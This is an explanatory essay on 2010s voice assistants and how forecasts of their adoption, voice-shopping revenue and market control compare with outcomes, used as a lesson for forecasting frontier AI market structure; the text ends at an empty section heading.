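# Voice Assistants and the Forecasting of AI Market Structure

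## What voice assistants were and what market structure means

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests on a phone, speaker or computer. The most important in the 2010s were Apple's Siri, Google Now, Microsoft's Cortana, Amazon's Alexa and the Google Assistant. Analysts, companies and regulators predicted that people would soon do much of their computing by voice, and that the few firms behind the assistants would control which other businesses could reach customers through them. People bought the devices, but the expected spending did not follow, and the firms did not gain the predicted control.

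People now make similar predictions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the products that run on them. Anyone who has to forecast how many firms will supply frontier AI, or judge someone else's forecast, can learn from what happened with voice assistants.

### Five assistants and what their owners wanted from them

Siri came first. Apple bought the small company that had made it and announced it on 4 October 2011 as a feature of the new iPhone 4S, which went on sale ten days later. Siri set reminders, sent messages, searched the web and answered questions about weather or traffic, at first as a beta (an unfinished public version) in English, French and German. Apple hoped Siri would help sell phones. It gave its new operating system free to owners of two older iPhones but offered Siri only on the 4S (Apple, 2011), so anyone who wanted Siri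 had to buy the new model.

Google announced Google Now on 27 June 2012 as part of a new version of Android, its phone software. Google Now worked mostly silently, showing cards with the weather, commute traffic or a team's latest score before the phone's owner asked for them. A redesigned voice search in the same release spoke answers aloud. According to Google's *Android @ I/O* (2012), the update went first to two phones, the Galaxy Nexus and Nexus S, and a tablet, the Motorola Xoom. Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a phone that supplied answers through Google gave people fewer reasons to look elsewhere.

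Microsoft (2014) presented Cortana at its Build developer conference on 2 April 2014. Cortana ran first on Windows phones and later on Windows computers, and Microsoft withdrew it in 2023. It drew its answers from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and kept a "notebook" of the owner's interests, such as flights, news and the daily commute. Judging by its launch post, Microsoft hoped Cortana would help sell Windows phones, which trailed far behind Android and the iPhone, and bring traffic to Bing. Pressing the phone's search button opened Cortana, and some of the notebook's contents also appeared on Bing's website.

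Amazon had no successful phone, so it put its assistant in a loudspeaker. The Echo had seven microphones and could pick up a request from across a room. Fortune (2014) reported that it launched on 6 November 2014, by invitation only, at $199, or $99 for Amazon Prime members. Amazon (2015) opened sales to all US customers the following June at $179.99. By then, owners could reorder products by voice, using the payment and shipping details Amazon already held. Amazon counted on that kind of spending. GeekWire, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Amazon used an internal metric called "downstream impact" to credit each device with what its owners went on to spend elsewhere at Amazon.

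Google replaced Google Now with the Google Assistant, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced on 18 May 2016. The Assistant could hold a two-way conversation, and Google previewed it in a messaging app, Allo, and a speaker, Google Home. Pichai (2016), in *I/O*, presented it as the next step after the search page, saying that people now expected Google to help them buy cinema tickets or choose a restaurant as well as find information. That October, Pichai (2016), in *Google Assistant is Here*, introduced the Pixel as the first phone with the Assistant built in and promised to connect its users with developers, publishers and businesses. Google already connected people who searched with businesses that wanted customers, and the Assistant offered a way to keep that role when people stopped typing their searches.

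None of the four companies charged for its assistant. Each expected to earn its return from phones, advertising or groceries instead, so the price of an assistant is a poor measure of what it was worth to its owner.

### One request, from wake word to reply

Suppose an Echo owner in 2017 says "Alexa" and then asks Plan My Trip to arrange a trip from Seattle to Portland on Friday. Plan My Trip is a skill, Amazon's name for a third-party voice application. The example comes from *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill*, Amazon's guide for outside developers.

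A program on the Echo continuously checks the microphone signal for the wake word, "Alexa", and the Echo starts streaming audio to Amazon's data centres only after a match. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) found that this program gives each possible match a score between 0 and 1, and that the Echo also reports where in the recording the word seems to occur. A second detector in the data centre then checks the match.

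Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes how Amazon did this for skills. The recogniser combined a general statistical model of the language with a small grammar built from phrases supplied by the skill's developer, which biased it towards the words the developer expected users to say.

Amazon's software then matches the text to an *intent*, which stands for one action that a user may want. The developer of Plan My Trip has defined an intent called PlanMyTrip, with three *slots*, or blanks to fill, called fromCity, toCity and travelDate. The developer has also written sample utterances for it, such as "i want to visit {toCity}". One part of the software compiles these samples into a recogniser for the listed phrases, and a statistical part, which learns from the same samples, handles less exact wording. The result is a filled-in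 form with the intent PlanMyTrip, the two cities and the date of the coming Friday. Kumar and colleagues compared this form to a function call in a computer program, with the intent as the function and the slots as its parameters. If the owner had left out the date, the Echo could have asked for it with a question that the developer had written in advance.

Alexa sends the form to the developer's own web service, which stores the trip and returns a line of text. Amazon's software converts the text to speech, and the Echo plays it.

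The matching was the weak point. Gartner (2016), a market research firm, judged that speech-to-text had matured but that interpreting the words still needed improvement. Developers could supply only a limited number of samples. Amazon also isolated each skill from the rest of Alexa so that a bad one could not harm the whole service. Users therefore had to enable a skill and then call it by name, which, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledged, made skills harder to reach and the conversation less natural. Developers nonetheless built more than 25,000 skills by November 2017, and Google and Microsoft launched kits on similar principles.

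A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to continue a passage word by word, takes over the matching step. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, recalled in All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025) that developers once had to anticipate exact phrases and maintain long lists of them. With Alexa+, Amazon's 2025 rebuild of the assistant, developers describe what their service can do through an API, a fixed set of commands that other programs can send to it. The model chooses the command and its values based on the user's own wording, so "Get me to Portland before the weekend" no longer has to resemble a phrase on a list. According to Amazon, the model can also send several commands in sequence, for instance to book a restaurant table and then text the plan to a friend.

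Amazon conceded in the same post that the language models behind this flexibility often give different answers to the same question and sometimes make things up, which is a serious fault in software that controls the devices in a home. The change also affects competition. In the 2010s, a developer who had written phrase lists for Alexa had to do similar work again for Google or Microsoft. If a single API can serve any capable model, supporting another assistant takes less work, and a newcomer can attract developers more easily.

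### Concentration, market power and profit

Market structure is the number and size of the firms that supply a market, and how easily others can enter. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of the market. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms. Market power is the ability to raise prices or impose terms without losing most customers. Forecasters often infer market power from concentration, and profit from market power, as though each guaranteed the next.

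Two firms can hold an entire market and still have little power over price. Suppose two petrol stations at a rural crossroads sell all the fuel for miles around, and each litre costs them $1.50 to supply. If one charges $1.60, the other can charge $1.59 and take nearly every driver, so they keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $1.50 and neither makes much profit. This result requires that the fuel is the same, drivers can see both prices, either station could serve everyone, and the owners do not agree to keep prices up. If one of these conditions fails, the stations may gain some power over price.

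The only supplier in a market can still lack power over prices. A coach company that runs alone on a route has little room to raise fares if a rival could start running buses on the same route next week. A firm also cannot charge much for something that people can easily do without. And a firm with some power over prices can still lose money if its fixed costs are high enough.

The European market for voice assistants was concentrated. According to the European Commission's *Final report* (2022) on internet-connected consumer goods, which drew on replies from more than 200 companies, the leading assistants in the EU were Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri. Respondents thought that building another general-purpose assistant would be almost prohibitively expensive and that new rivals were unlikely in the short term. But the inquiry also found that phone apps remained the most popular way to control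 connected devices, so households could control theirs without a voice assistant.

Voice assistants were not profitable either, at least at Amazon, whose devices division lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to GeekWire's account of the Journal's report. That figure covers more than Alexa, and a loss does not prove that a firm lacks power, since it may be spending now to gain a position it hopes to exploit later. The European Commission also found that Amazon, Google and Apple set the terms on which other companies' products could connect to theirs, mostly without negotiation, which gave them power over device makers regardless of what they earned from households.

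### Four forces that can concentrate a market

Four forces come up again and again in arguments about whether a few firms will take over a market.

- A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, or as more outside developers build for it. A messaging app is useless to someone whose friends have not installed it, and a games console with few games is hard to sell.
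- Economies of scale mean that the average cost of a product falls as output grows, usually because the seller spreads a large fixed cost over more sales. A film that costs $100 million to make costs $100 per ticket if a million people see it and $1 per ticket if a hundred million do.
- A switching cost is the money, time or lost data that a customer bears when changing supplier. People stay with a mediocre bank because moving means redirecting their salary and every regular payment.
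- A default is the product that a device uses unless its owner changes the setting. Many people keep the web browser that came with their computer, including some who would prefer another if they tried it.

Network effects and economies of scale favor larger firms, so they can turn a small lead into a large one. Switching costs and defaults help a firm of any size keep the customers it already has. Any of the four can be too weak to matter in a particular market.

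### The layers of frontier AI

Frontier AI is a stack of markets. The bottom layer is chips, the specialised processors that train and run the models, most of them Nvidia designs. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the models in the next layer. Some publish a model's trained parameters so that others can run it, which makes it an open-weight model. The top layer is the applications people use, including chatbots, coding tools and the new voice assistants.

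A company can work in several layers and still depend on other companies. Former employees told Fortune (2024) that Amazon had too little data and too few specialised chips for its own Alexa model to compete with OpenAI's. Alexa+, which Amazon announced the next year, sent each request to whichever of several models suited it best. These included Nova, which is Amazon's own, and Claude, from Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested billions of dollars. Alexa+ reached them through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for models. Apple controls both the iPhone and Siri, yet the version of Siri it released in September 2026 came out of a partnership with a direct rival, Google, and its Gemini models.

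Concentration in one layer is therefore weak evidence of concentration in the next. A single firm could dominate chips while dozens compete in applications, or a few model developers could supply thousands of products whose owners have no models of their own. Several of the companies that competed in voice assistants are competing again in this stack, and the earlier contest has gone on long enough for a forecaster to compare the expected effect of each force with what happened. Which of these forces, if any, will determine how many firms supply frontier AI, and what can we learn from voice assistants about predicting it?

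## Checking the forecasts of adoption, use and revenue

Forecasters in the 2010s predicted how many people would buy voice assistant devices, how much people would use them and how much revenue would result. They gave numbers and dates, so anyone can now check their forecasts. These forecasts matter for market structure because a firm gains little from dominating a market that stays small.

### What the forecasters predicted

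Andrew Ng, then a senior scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most repeated forecast. In September 2014 he told an audience that within five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images", as McNulty reported in *In 5 Years, 50% of Our Search Queries Will Be on Speech* (2014). At the time, about 10% of Baidu's searches came by voice and far fewer by image. Marketers later turned this into a claim that voice alone would make up half of all searches by 2020, and credited it to comScore, a company that measures online audiences. When Brodie Clark, who writes about search marketing, emailed comScore about the figure, the company replied that it had never published it and that the forecast was Ng's.

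The retelling dropped images, moved the deadline from 2019 to 2020 and left out the condition that progress continue at its current rate. It also applied a Chinese company's forecast to the whole world. Clark quotes another marketer, Peter Macinkovic, who pointed out that Chinese speakers have more reason to talk to their phones because typing Chinese is slow. Although people cite comScore for the 50% figure, it never made that forecast, and Ng's forecast used a different measure.

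In October 2016, Gartner predicted that spending on speakers with a built-in assistant would rise from $360 million in 2015 to $2.1 billion in 2020, when it expected 3.3% of the world's households to own one. In another forecast from late 2016, which the voice technology news site Voicebot quotes in *No Screen?*, Gartner predicted that 30% of web browsing sessions would take place without a screen by 2020. Voicebot noted that mobile devices had taken eight years to reach 30% of browsing and that voice would need only about five.

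In December Gartner (2016) also forecast that 20% of all smartphone interactions would go through assistants by 2019. In its survey of 3,021 people in the US, the UK and China, 42% of the Americans and 32% of the British had used an assistant on their phone in the previous three months. These figures are shares of people, not of interactions, so someone who asks Siri for the weather once a month counts as a user even if they do everything else by touch. Gartner reported that 54% of British and American respondents had used Siri, which is more than the share that had used any assistant, so the two percentages must describe different groups of people.

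Investment firms forecast money. According to Business Insider's *Amazon's Echo and Alexa could add $11 billion in revenue by 2020*, the investment firm Mizuho estimated in September 2016 that Echo sales would bring Amazon $4 billion in 2020 and that purchases through the devices would bring another $7 billion. Mizuho got the $7 billion by multiplying four numbers. It expected Amazon to sell about 113 million Echo devices in all, assumed that owners would use half of them to shop, and assumed five purchases a year of $25 each:

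113 million × 0.5 × 5 × $25 ≈ $7.1 billion

The bank RBC Capital Markets forecast a similar total in 2017. According to Retail Dive's summary of its note, RBC expected Alexa to bring in $10 billion by 2020, about half of it from selling 60 million devices, and expected 128 million devices to have reached customers by then. The rest depended on shopping. RBC thought Amazon might have 500 million active customers by 2020, that 40% of those in the US and 25% elsewhere would adopt Alexa, and that each would spend about $40 through it. Even if only 25% of all customers adopted it, 125 million people would spend $5 billion.

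In December 2018, RBC raised its forecast for Alexa to between $18 billion and $19 billion by 2021. Business Insider's *Amazon's Alexa could be a $19 billion business by 2021, RBC says* (2018) divides this into $9.2 billion from devices and $9.4 billion from extra shopping by voice, plus some revenue from the platform itself. RBC's main new evidence was a survey in which 41% of people owned a voice-activated device, up from 21.5% a year before. The survey was good evidence about ownership, but RBC also used it to support a higher forecast of shopping.

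The largest forecast came from OC&C Strategy Consultants in February 2018. Voicebot's *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S* reported that OC&C put US voice shopping at $1.8 billion in 2017 and expected it to reach $40 billion by 2022, with the share of American homes that had smart speakers rising from 13% to 55%. OC&C's other numbers roughly reproduce its 2017 figure. The US had about 126 million households, so 13% is about 16 million. If 36% of those shopped by voice and each spent $300 a year, the total is just under $1.8 billion.

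By the same calculation, if speakers spread to 55% of homes but owners' habits stayed the same, voice shopping would come to about $8 billion. Reaching $40 billion required a further fivefold increase, which had to come from more owners shopping by voice or from each of them spending more.

| Date | Forecaster | Measure | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Andrew Ng | Half of search queries by speech or image | 2019 | Cannot be scored: it is unclear which search engines it covered, and only they can count such queries |
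| October 2016 | Gartner | $2.1 billion spent on assistant speakers; 3.3% of the world's households own one | 2020 | Cannot be scored exactly; probably too low |
| 2016 | Gartner | 30% of browsing sessions without a screen | 2020 | Cannot be scored exactly; almost certainly missed |
| December 2016 | Gartner | 20% of smartphone interactions through assistants | 2019 | Cannot be scored: Gartner did not define an interaction |
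| September 2016 | Mizuho | 113 million Echo devices sold | 2020 | Probably met |
| September 2016 | Mizuho | $11 billion in revenue, $7 billion of it from shopping | 2020 | Shopping missed by a wide margin; Amazon does not publish device revenue |
| 2017 | RBC | 128 million Alexa devices | 2020 | Almost certainly met |
| 2017 | RBC | $10 billion in revenue | 2020 | Shopping half missed; device half cannot be scored |
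| February 2018 | OC&C | Speakers in 55% of US homes | 2022 | Probably missed |
| February 2018 | OC&C | $40 billion of US voice shopping | 2022 | Missed, though there is no exact total |
| December 2018 | RBC | $18–19 billion in revenue, $9.4 billion of it from shopping | 2021 | Shopping half missed; device half cannot be scored |

### Devices did better than use or money

Amazon sold about as many devices as the banks expected, or more. Dave Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, said in January 2019 that customers had bought more than 100 million devices with Alexa on board, according to PhoneArena's *Amazon executive reveals that over 100 million devices with Alexa*. Reaching RBC's forecast of 128 million would therefore have taken fewer than 28 million more in two years. GeekWire reported that the total had passed 500 million by May 2023, and in January 2026 an Amazon executive put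 it above 600 million, according to Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption*.

These totals count devices that Amazon and other companies have sold, including any no longer in use. The 500 million also includes products other than speakers. BNN Bloomberg reported that most were Echo speakers and Fire TV streaming sticks and televisions. Mizuho had forecast Echo devices only, so its 113 million is harder to check than RBC's 128 million. Different people may also have counted different things. In August 2018, sources inside Amazon put the number sold at 50 million, and that total is unlikely to have doubled in the five months before Limp's interview, even with Christmas in between.

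Some forecasts of how many homes would own a speaker were too high, and others were too low. The world has roughly 2 billion households, so Gartner's forecast of 3.3% comes to about 66 million. *Alexa, Let's Go Shopping*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, cites expert estimates of 100 million speakers in use in 2018 and a projected 225 million in 2020. At 1.8 speakers per owner, the average in one Voicebot survey, 225 million speakers would mean about 125 million owners, far more than Gartner expected.

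OC&C's forecast that 55% of American homes would have a smart speaker was probably too high. Voicebot's *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* (2021) reports, from internal Amazon documents, that a quarter of American homes had an Alexa device. To reach 55%, other companies would have needed to put speakers into another 30% of homes, ones without an Alexa device, even though Amazon outsold all of them. Unit sales did well while the share of homes fell short, partly because the same people bought several speakers.

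Forecasts of use are harder to check, but a simple calculation makes the forecast that 30% of browsing sessions would be screenless look implausible. Alexa at one point handled a billion interactions a week, according to CE Pro. If owners were then using 100 million devices, each device handled about ten requests a week. Those ten would make up 30% of the owner's browsing sessions only if the owner opened the web on a screen no more than about 23 times a week, or about three times a day. This calculation favors the forecast, because it counts every timer and song request as a browsing session and leaves out everyone who had no device.

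The forecasts of shopping revenue were all far too high. Mizuho's was for 2020 and OC&C's for 2022. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *WSJ*, concluded that the idea of people spending meaningful sums through Alexa "didn't take off". Amazon's devices division lost $25 billion from 2017 to 2021, but Pixel Envy pointed out that this figure probably includes Fire TV sticks, Ring doorbells and Kindle readers as well as Alexa products, so nobody outside Amazon can say how much of the loss came from Alexa.

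Other reports are consistent with losses on this scale. Fortune (2022) cited earlier Journal reporting of more than $5 billion a year, and said that Amazon's devices division would bear the largest share of about 10,000 job cuts. Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?* describes a Business Insider report that Amazon's Worldwide Digital division lost over $3 billion in the first quarter of 2022 and was heading for a loss of more than $10 billion that year. Most of the loss came from Alexa and other devices, but the division also ran Prime Video streaming, so the $10 billion figure is not for Alexa alone.

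Selling the speakers too cheaply seems to account for very little of this loss. Business Insider's *Amazon is reportedly spending billions of dollars* (2021), citing documents that Bloomberg had seen, reported that in 2018 Amazon projected a loss of $5 per device and $4.2 billion in fixed costs for 2021. Limp's two totals imply that companies sold roughly 90 million Alexa devices a year between 2019 and 2023. At $5 each, the loss on devices would be $450 million a year, about a tenth of the fixed costs. Amazon had to pay the more than 10,000 people who worked on Alexa whether or not customers used it to shop.

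Amazon defended the business without disputing the loss. A spokesperson told GeekWire in a statement that the division had built "numerous profitable businesses" and that Amazon also values what customers do with its services after buying a device. Whether it made sense to keep funding Alexa on that basis is a question about cross-subsidy (covering one product's losses with profits from another), which comes up again under defaults.

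### The 2018 leak and the surveys

The best evidence on voice shopping comes from inside Amazon. Anand's *The Reality Behind Voice Shopping Hype* (2018), published in August by the news site The Information, cited two people briefed on the company's internal figures. They said that Amazon had sold about 50 million Alexa devices, and that about 2% of people with the devices had bought something by voice so far that year. One of them said that about 90% of those buyers had not tried it again.

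Multiplying these numbers gives a striking result, which HotHardware's *Amazon Echo Data Leak Highlights Significant Hurdles To Voice Shopping Adoption* worked out at the time:

50 million × 2% = 1 million buyers
1 million × 10% = 100,000 repeat buyers

The calculation treats 50 million devices as 50 million owners, but many people owned more than one. At 1.8 devices each, there would be about 28 million owners, 560,000 buyers and 56,000 repeat buyers. However, the share of repeat buyers will have grown later, because someone who first bought by voice in July had little time to do it again by early August. The figure of 100,000 repeat buyers is therefore rough, but even several times that number would be tiny next to 50 million devices.

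Mizuho's formula gives far less revenue with the leaked rates. If 2% of 113 million devices produced a buyer, Amazon would have had about 2.3 million buyers. If nine in ten of them bought once at $25 and the rest bought five times, Amazon would have taken in about $80 million, roughly a ninetieth of the $7 billion that Mizuho predicted. Mizuho was about right on the number of devices, but it assumed that owners would shop with half of them, which was 25 times too high, and most buyers made far fewer than the five purchases it assumed.

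Surveys had suggested something very different. RBC's 2016 survey found that 26% of owners shopped by voice "very" or "somewhat" often. OC&C surveyed 1,500 speaker owners in December 2017, and 44% of owners said they had bought something with the device in the past year, according to OC&C's *Voice shopping in the UK to be worth £3.5bn by 2022* (2018). Voicebot's *The Information Says Alexa Struggles with Voice Commerce* (2018) put the usual range at 17% to 35%, and offered four possible reasons for the gap:

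- The leak covered only 2018, while many surveys asked whether people had ever bought by voice.
- Nobody knew which months of 2018 the 2% covered.
- The leak may have counted owners worldwide, while most surveys covered the US, where voice shopping may have been more common.
- The source may have seen figures for only one category of products.

Some of these can be tested with rough numbers. If the 2% covered seven months, a full year might bring it to 3.4%. If only half of the owners lived in countries where people shopped by voice, the rate among those owners would double to about 7%. If an equal number of people had bought by voice in earlier years but not in 2018, the rate would reach about 14%. These adjustments are all generous, and together they still fall just short of the bottom of the survey range.

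How people define shopping probably explains more. Anand reported that 20% of owners had used voice shopping commands in a wider sense, such as asking "Where is my stuff?" about orders they had probably placed on another device, and that figure is within the range the surveys found. Someone who has asked Alexa about a parcel or put batteries on a list may well tell a survey that they have shopped by voice. Surveys that asked about each step separately found fewer owners at the ordering stage. According to Voicebot, Edison Research found that 33% of owners had researched a product by speaker and 25% had added an item to a cart, but only 17% had ordered something new.

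A survey can also count the same purchase several times. If one person in a family of four buys dishwasher tablets through the kitchen speaker, all four may say that the household shops by voice, but Amazon records one purchase on one account. People also forget when they bought something, and those who join survey panels may be keener on gadgets than other owners. The gap between surveys and Amazon's records is widest for regular shopping. In a 2018 Voicebot survey, about 16% of owners said they shopped by speaker every month, while Amazon's leaked figures imply that about 0.2% had bought by voice more than once that year. Different definitions of shopping may explain part of the gap, but many people probably also overstated what they did, a possibility that MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest 'voice-commerce' virtually nonexistent* raised.

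Amazon objected to the leak's account, and a spokeswoman told Anand that "Millions of customers use Alexa to shop". This is hard to reconcile with 2% of 50 million devices, which is at most 1 million buyers, but it fits the 20% who used shopping commands, which could be up to 10 million people. The statement gave no purchase rate to compare with the leaked one. The leak has weaknesses too, since its sources were anonymous and only one gave the 90% figure.

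OC&C based its forecast on a survey of speaker owners. If only 2% of the 16 million American homes with a speaker had bought something by voice in 2017, and each had spent $300, the market would have been about $100 million, one eighteenth of OC&C's $1.8 billion. OC&C then expected the market to grow 22-fold from that inflated base. Forecasters who work from surveys should look for a record of what people paid before projecting growth. Such a record was available in 2018, although it came from a leak.

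### Why use stalled

Amazon's documents show that some Alexa users lost interest quickly. *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* (Anand, 2021), published in Bloomberg Businessweek, reported that in some years 15% to 25% of new users had stopped using their device by the second week. According to a 2019 planning document, new users found half of the features they would ever use within three hours. By 2020 Amazon's analysts had concluded that the smart speaker market had "passed its growth phase" and would grow only 1.2% a year.

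Amazon called many of these numbers outdated or wrong. It said that the three-hour figure came from research in 2016, and that the vast majority of people who registered a device were still active a month later. This may be consistent with the leaked figures, since 75% to 85% could also be called a vast majority. Either way, most owners kept using Alexa, but not in ways that made Amazon money, so abandoned speakers cannot be the main reason that revenue fell so far short.

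Part of the explanation must be that the assistants understood too little, because classic Alexa mostly handled single commands and a purchase can take several steps. Gartner judged in 2016 that interpreting speech still needed work, and strategy+business' *Shopping by Voice a Hard Sell for Consumers* argued that devices had spread faster than the software improved. But many owners gave shopping commands that Alexa did understand, then placed their orders elsewhere.

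Another explanation is that people could not find out what Alexa could do. By August 2018 outside developers had written more than 45,000 skills, and owners had to know a skill's name to use it. This hurt developers, which is relevant to network effects, but it explains much less about shopping with Amazon itself, because Amazon built ordering into Alexa and customers did not need to find a skill. Amazon also advertised voice ordering and offered discounts on voice purchases, including on Prime Day, its annual sale.

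The best explanation is that people mostly wanted Alexa for tasks worth little money. Owners used speakers mainly for music, weather, timers and simple questions. Fortune, citing people who had spoken to the Journal, reported that many customers used Alexa for only a few functions. This also explains why the few voice shoppers mostly bought paper towels, detergent and other staples. A person can reorder the same detergent without looking at anything, but most people want to see reviews, prices and pictures before buying a camera or a book, and a phone shows these faster than a voice can read them out.

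Owners also had no reason to pay for these tasks. Amazon sold the devices at about cost, so it had to make its money from how people used them. To cover $4.2 billion in fixed costs from a billion interactions a week, it would have needed to earn about eight cents on each one. A question about the weather earns nothing unless someone pays to advertise next to it, and Amazon was only testing audio advertising. Jo Jaquinta, an outside developer who had built more than a dozen skills for clients, told Anand in 2018 that he knew of no app that had paid for its own development, and that clients wanted publicity.

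The difficulty of charging for Alexa seems to have followed from the low value of its tasks, rather than being a separate cause. If Alexa had done something that people found hard to do in other ways, Amazon could have charged for it. GeekWire noted in 2024 that Amazon was considering a monthly fee of $5 to $10 for a more conversational Alexa, despite doubts inside the company that the plan would work. Alexa's weak understanding probably kept the value low, but it is hard to say how much an improvement would have helped, and Amazon only began to find out in 2025.

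### Alexa+ as a partial test

Alexa+ uses large language models instead of lists of phrases, which addresses one of these causes but not others. It understands far more, but an Echo without a screen still cannot show its owner twelve cameras side by side. If people shop much more with Alexa+ on the same speakers, weak understanding was a large part of the problem.

Amazon was slow to release the new assistant. In November 2024 Fortune (2024) reported from internal documents that Amazon had missed at least three target dates for announcing it, and that testers had rated it 4.57 out of 7, below Amazon's target. Amazon opened it to everyone in the US in February 2026. A month later Moz Thomas, an Amazon executive, told Modern Retail that customers were making three times as many purchases on devices as they had with the original version, and talking to Alexa twice as often. According to Modern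 Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026), Thomas also said that tens of millions of Prime members were already using it.

Tripled purchases suggest that understanding did matter. They do not show that voice shopping has become large, because Amazon has not published the number that tripled. Three times the 2% from the 2018 leak would be 6%, still below the lowest survey figure from that year. Dataconomy reported in January 2026, before the full launch, that shopping had tripled among early-access users. These people had chosen to try the new version and were probably keener than most, so later users may behave differently. Thomas said that use was still growing at a point where it would usually level off, but the general release was then only a month old.

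Amazon's largest numbers are for a different product, Alexa for Shopping, an assistant that it launched in May 2026 in its app, on its website and on Echo devices. It replaced Rufus, a shopping chatbot from 2024. Customers need neither an Echo nor a Prime membership to use it, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). In July Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that more than 350 million people had used it in the past year (Customer Experience Dive, 2026). Constantin's *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (2026) reported that the figure was over 400 million by the end of October and that interactions had grown 570% in a year.

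These users can hardly all be new to shopping with an AI assistant, because most of the twelve months came before the launch. Amazon includes Rufus users in the new totals, and Rufus alone had over 300 million users in 2025. The hundreds of millions of people Amazon reports as shopping with Alexa are therefore mostly people who used a shopping app's chatbot that Amazon has since renamed.

Amazon has not published a split between typed and spoken requests, so nobody outside the company knows how many of the 400 million type. When Modern Retail asked whether people used Alexa+ most on Echo devices, in the mobile app or in a browser, Thomas declined to answer. Most of the channels Amazon has added since January 2026 suit typing at least as well as speech. They include a website for Alexa+ and, in November 2026, a phone contact called Alexa Shopping that lets invited customers order by text message,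 as Rijo (2026) reported in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*. The 400 million therefore include an unknown number of people who never spoke to Alexa, which weakens the figure as evidence that the voice forecasts came true late. The growth of shopping on phones and websites fits the view that smart speakers were held back by the lack of a screen at least as well as the view that they were held back by a lack of understanding.

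Amazon also says that the assistant leads people to spend more. Jassy told analysts in October 2026 that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who do not, up from 40% in July. In 2025 Amazon reported that shoppers who used Rufus were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. These figures compare people who chose to use an assistant with people who did not, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, someone buying a washing machine is more likely to have questions than someone buying toothpaste, and would spend more even without an assistant.

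A made-up example shows how large a gap this can produce. Suppose 100 customers place one order each. Fifty spend $20 on household refills, and 50 spend $60 on something they had to choose. Ten of the refill buyers and 30 of the others consult the assistant, and it doesn't change what anyone buys. The 40 who used it spend $50 on average, because (10 × $20 + 30 × $60) ÷ 40 = $50. The 60 who did not use it spend about $33. Users therefore spend 50% more per order, the same gap that Jassy reported, even though the assistant had no effect on spending.

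Spending per order also leaves out how often people order. A customer who uses the assistant to combine several small purchases into one order will have a larger average order but may spend no more over the year. Amazon could measure the effect by giving the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its customers and comparing each half's total spending over several months. It would also need to separate spoken orders on speakers from typed orders elsewhere before using the result to judge the forecasts of the 2010s.

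## Checking the forecasts of who would control the market

Someone who asks a smart speaker for batteries lets the company that runs the assistant choose the brand and the shop. If enough people bought this way, every battery maker would have to accept that company's terms. Many forecasters in the 2010s expected companies to gain this kind of control, and regulators worried that they would.

The forecasts made up to three claims: that only a few firms would supply assistants, that a single firm would take most of the market, and that the suppliers would control other businesses' access to customers. A forecast can be right about one claim and wrong about another, so each claim needs its own score. Few forecasts included a number or a date, and some forecasters stood to gain from being believed.

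### Siri as a threat to Google search

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, testified on 21 September 2011 at a US Senate hearing on whether Google's power in search threatened competition. Apple announced Siri 13 days later, and Schmidt cited it in his written answers to the senators' follow-up questions, which the antitrust subcommittee released in November. *Response of Eric Schmidt, Executive Chairman, Google Inc* (Schmidt, 2011) described Siri, which had been on sale for three weeks, as "an entirely new approach to search technology" and quoted a Forbes commentator who saw it as a "Google killer".

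Senator Herb Kohl asked about Schmidt's September 2010 remark that neither Apple nor Facebook was a competitive threat and that Google's competitor was Bing. Schmidt replied that this had been "clearly wrong" and cited Siri as one of the developments in search that Google had to reckon with.

The dispute was over which products count as competing with a search engine. Senator Richard Blumenthal put Google's share of general searches at 65% or more in the US, 94% in Europe and 97% on smartphones. Schmidt accepted about 65% for the US, but only in a comparison with general search engines such as Bing and Yahoo. He wanted to include shopping and travel sites, social networks, phone apps and Siri. If Google answered 65 of every 100 queries typed into general search engines, and people put another 100 questions to these other services, Google's share of all 200 would be 32.5%.

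Schmidt argued that completely new models usually displace old technologies, so the senators should also ask "What new model might take the place of search?" With Siri, the phone's maker could decide where an answer came from.

Google had an obvious interest in this argument. Antitrust authorities in the US and Europe were investigating it at the time, as AFP reported in *Siri a challenge to Google search* (2011), and a company accused of monopoly benefits from having a strong rival. In *Yes, Google, Siri is a serious threat*, Kelleher (2011) noted that some people thought Schmidt was just playing down Google's position, and that others pointed out that Siri's default search engine was Google. Kelleher still took the threat seriously because Siri could send some questions to specialised services such as Yelp or Wolfram|Alpha, which would reduce Google to one of several suppliers that Apple's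 users didn't see.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. The court found that Google handled about 80% of US queries in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, when it handled almost 95% of mobile queries. The senators' 65% was counted differently, so the gap between 65% and 90% does not measure growth, but the court's own figures rose over a period that included Siri's first nine years. Google's share was highest on phones, where Siri should have hurt it most. At trial Google argued for a wider market definition, much like the one Schmidt had described, and the judge rejected that definition.

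Apple had the power Schmidt's argument implied, at least over Siri. It moved Siri's web results from Google to Bing in 2013 and back to Google in 2017. Google's share of search kept growing regardless, which suggests too few searches went through Siri for Apple's choice to matter much.

### Apps, homes and shops

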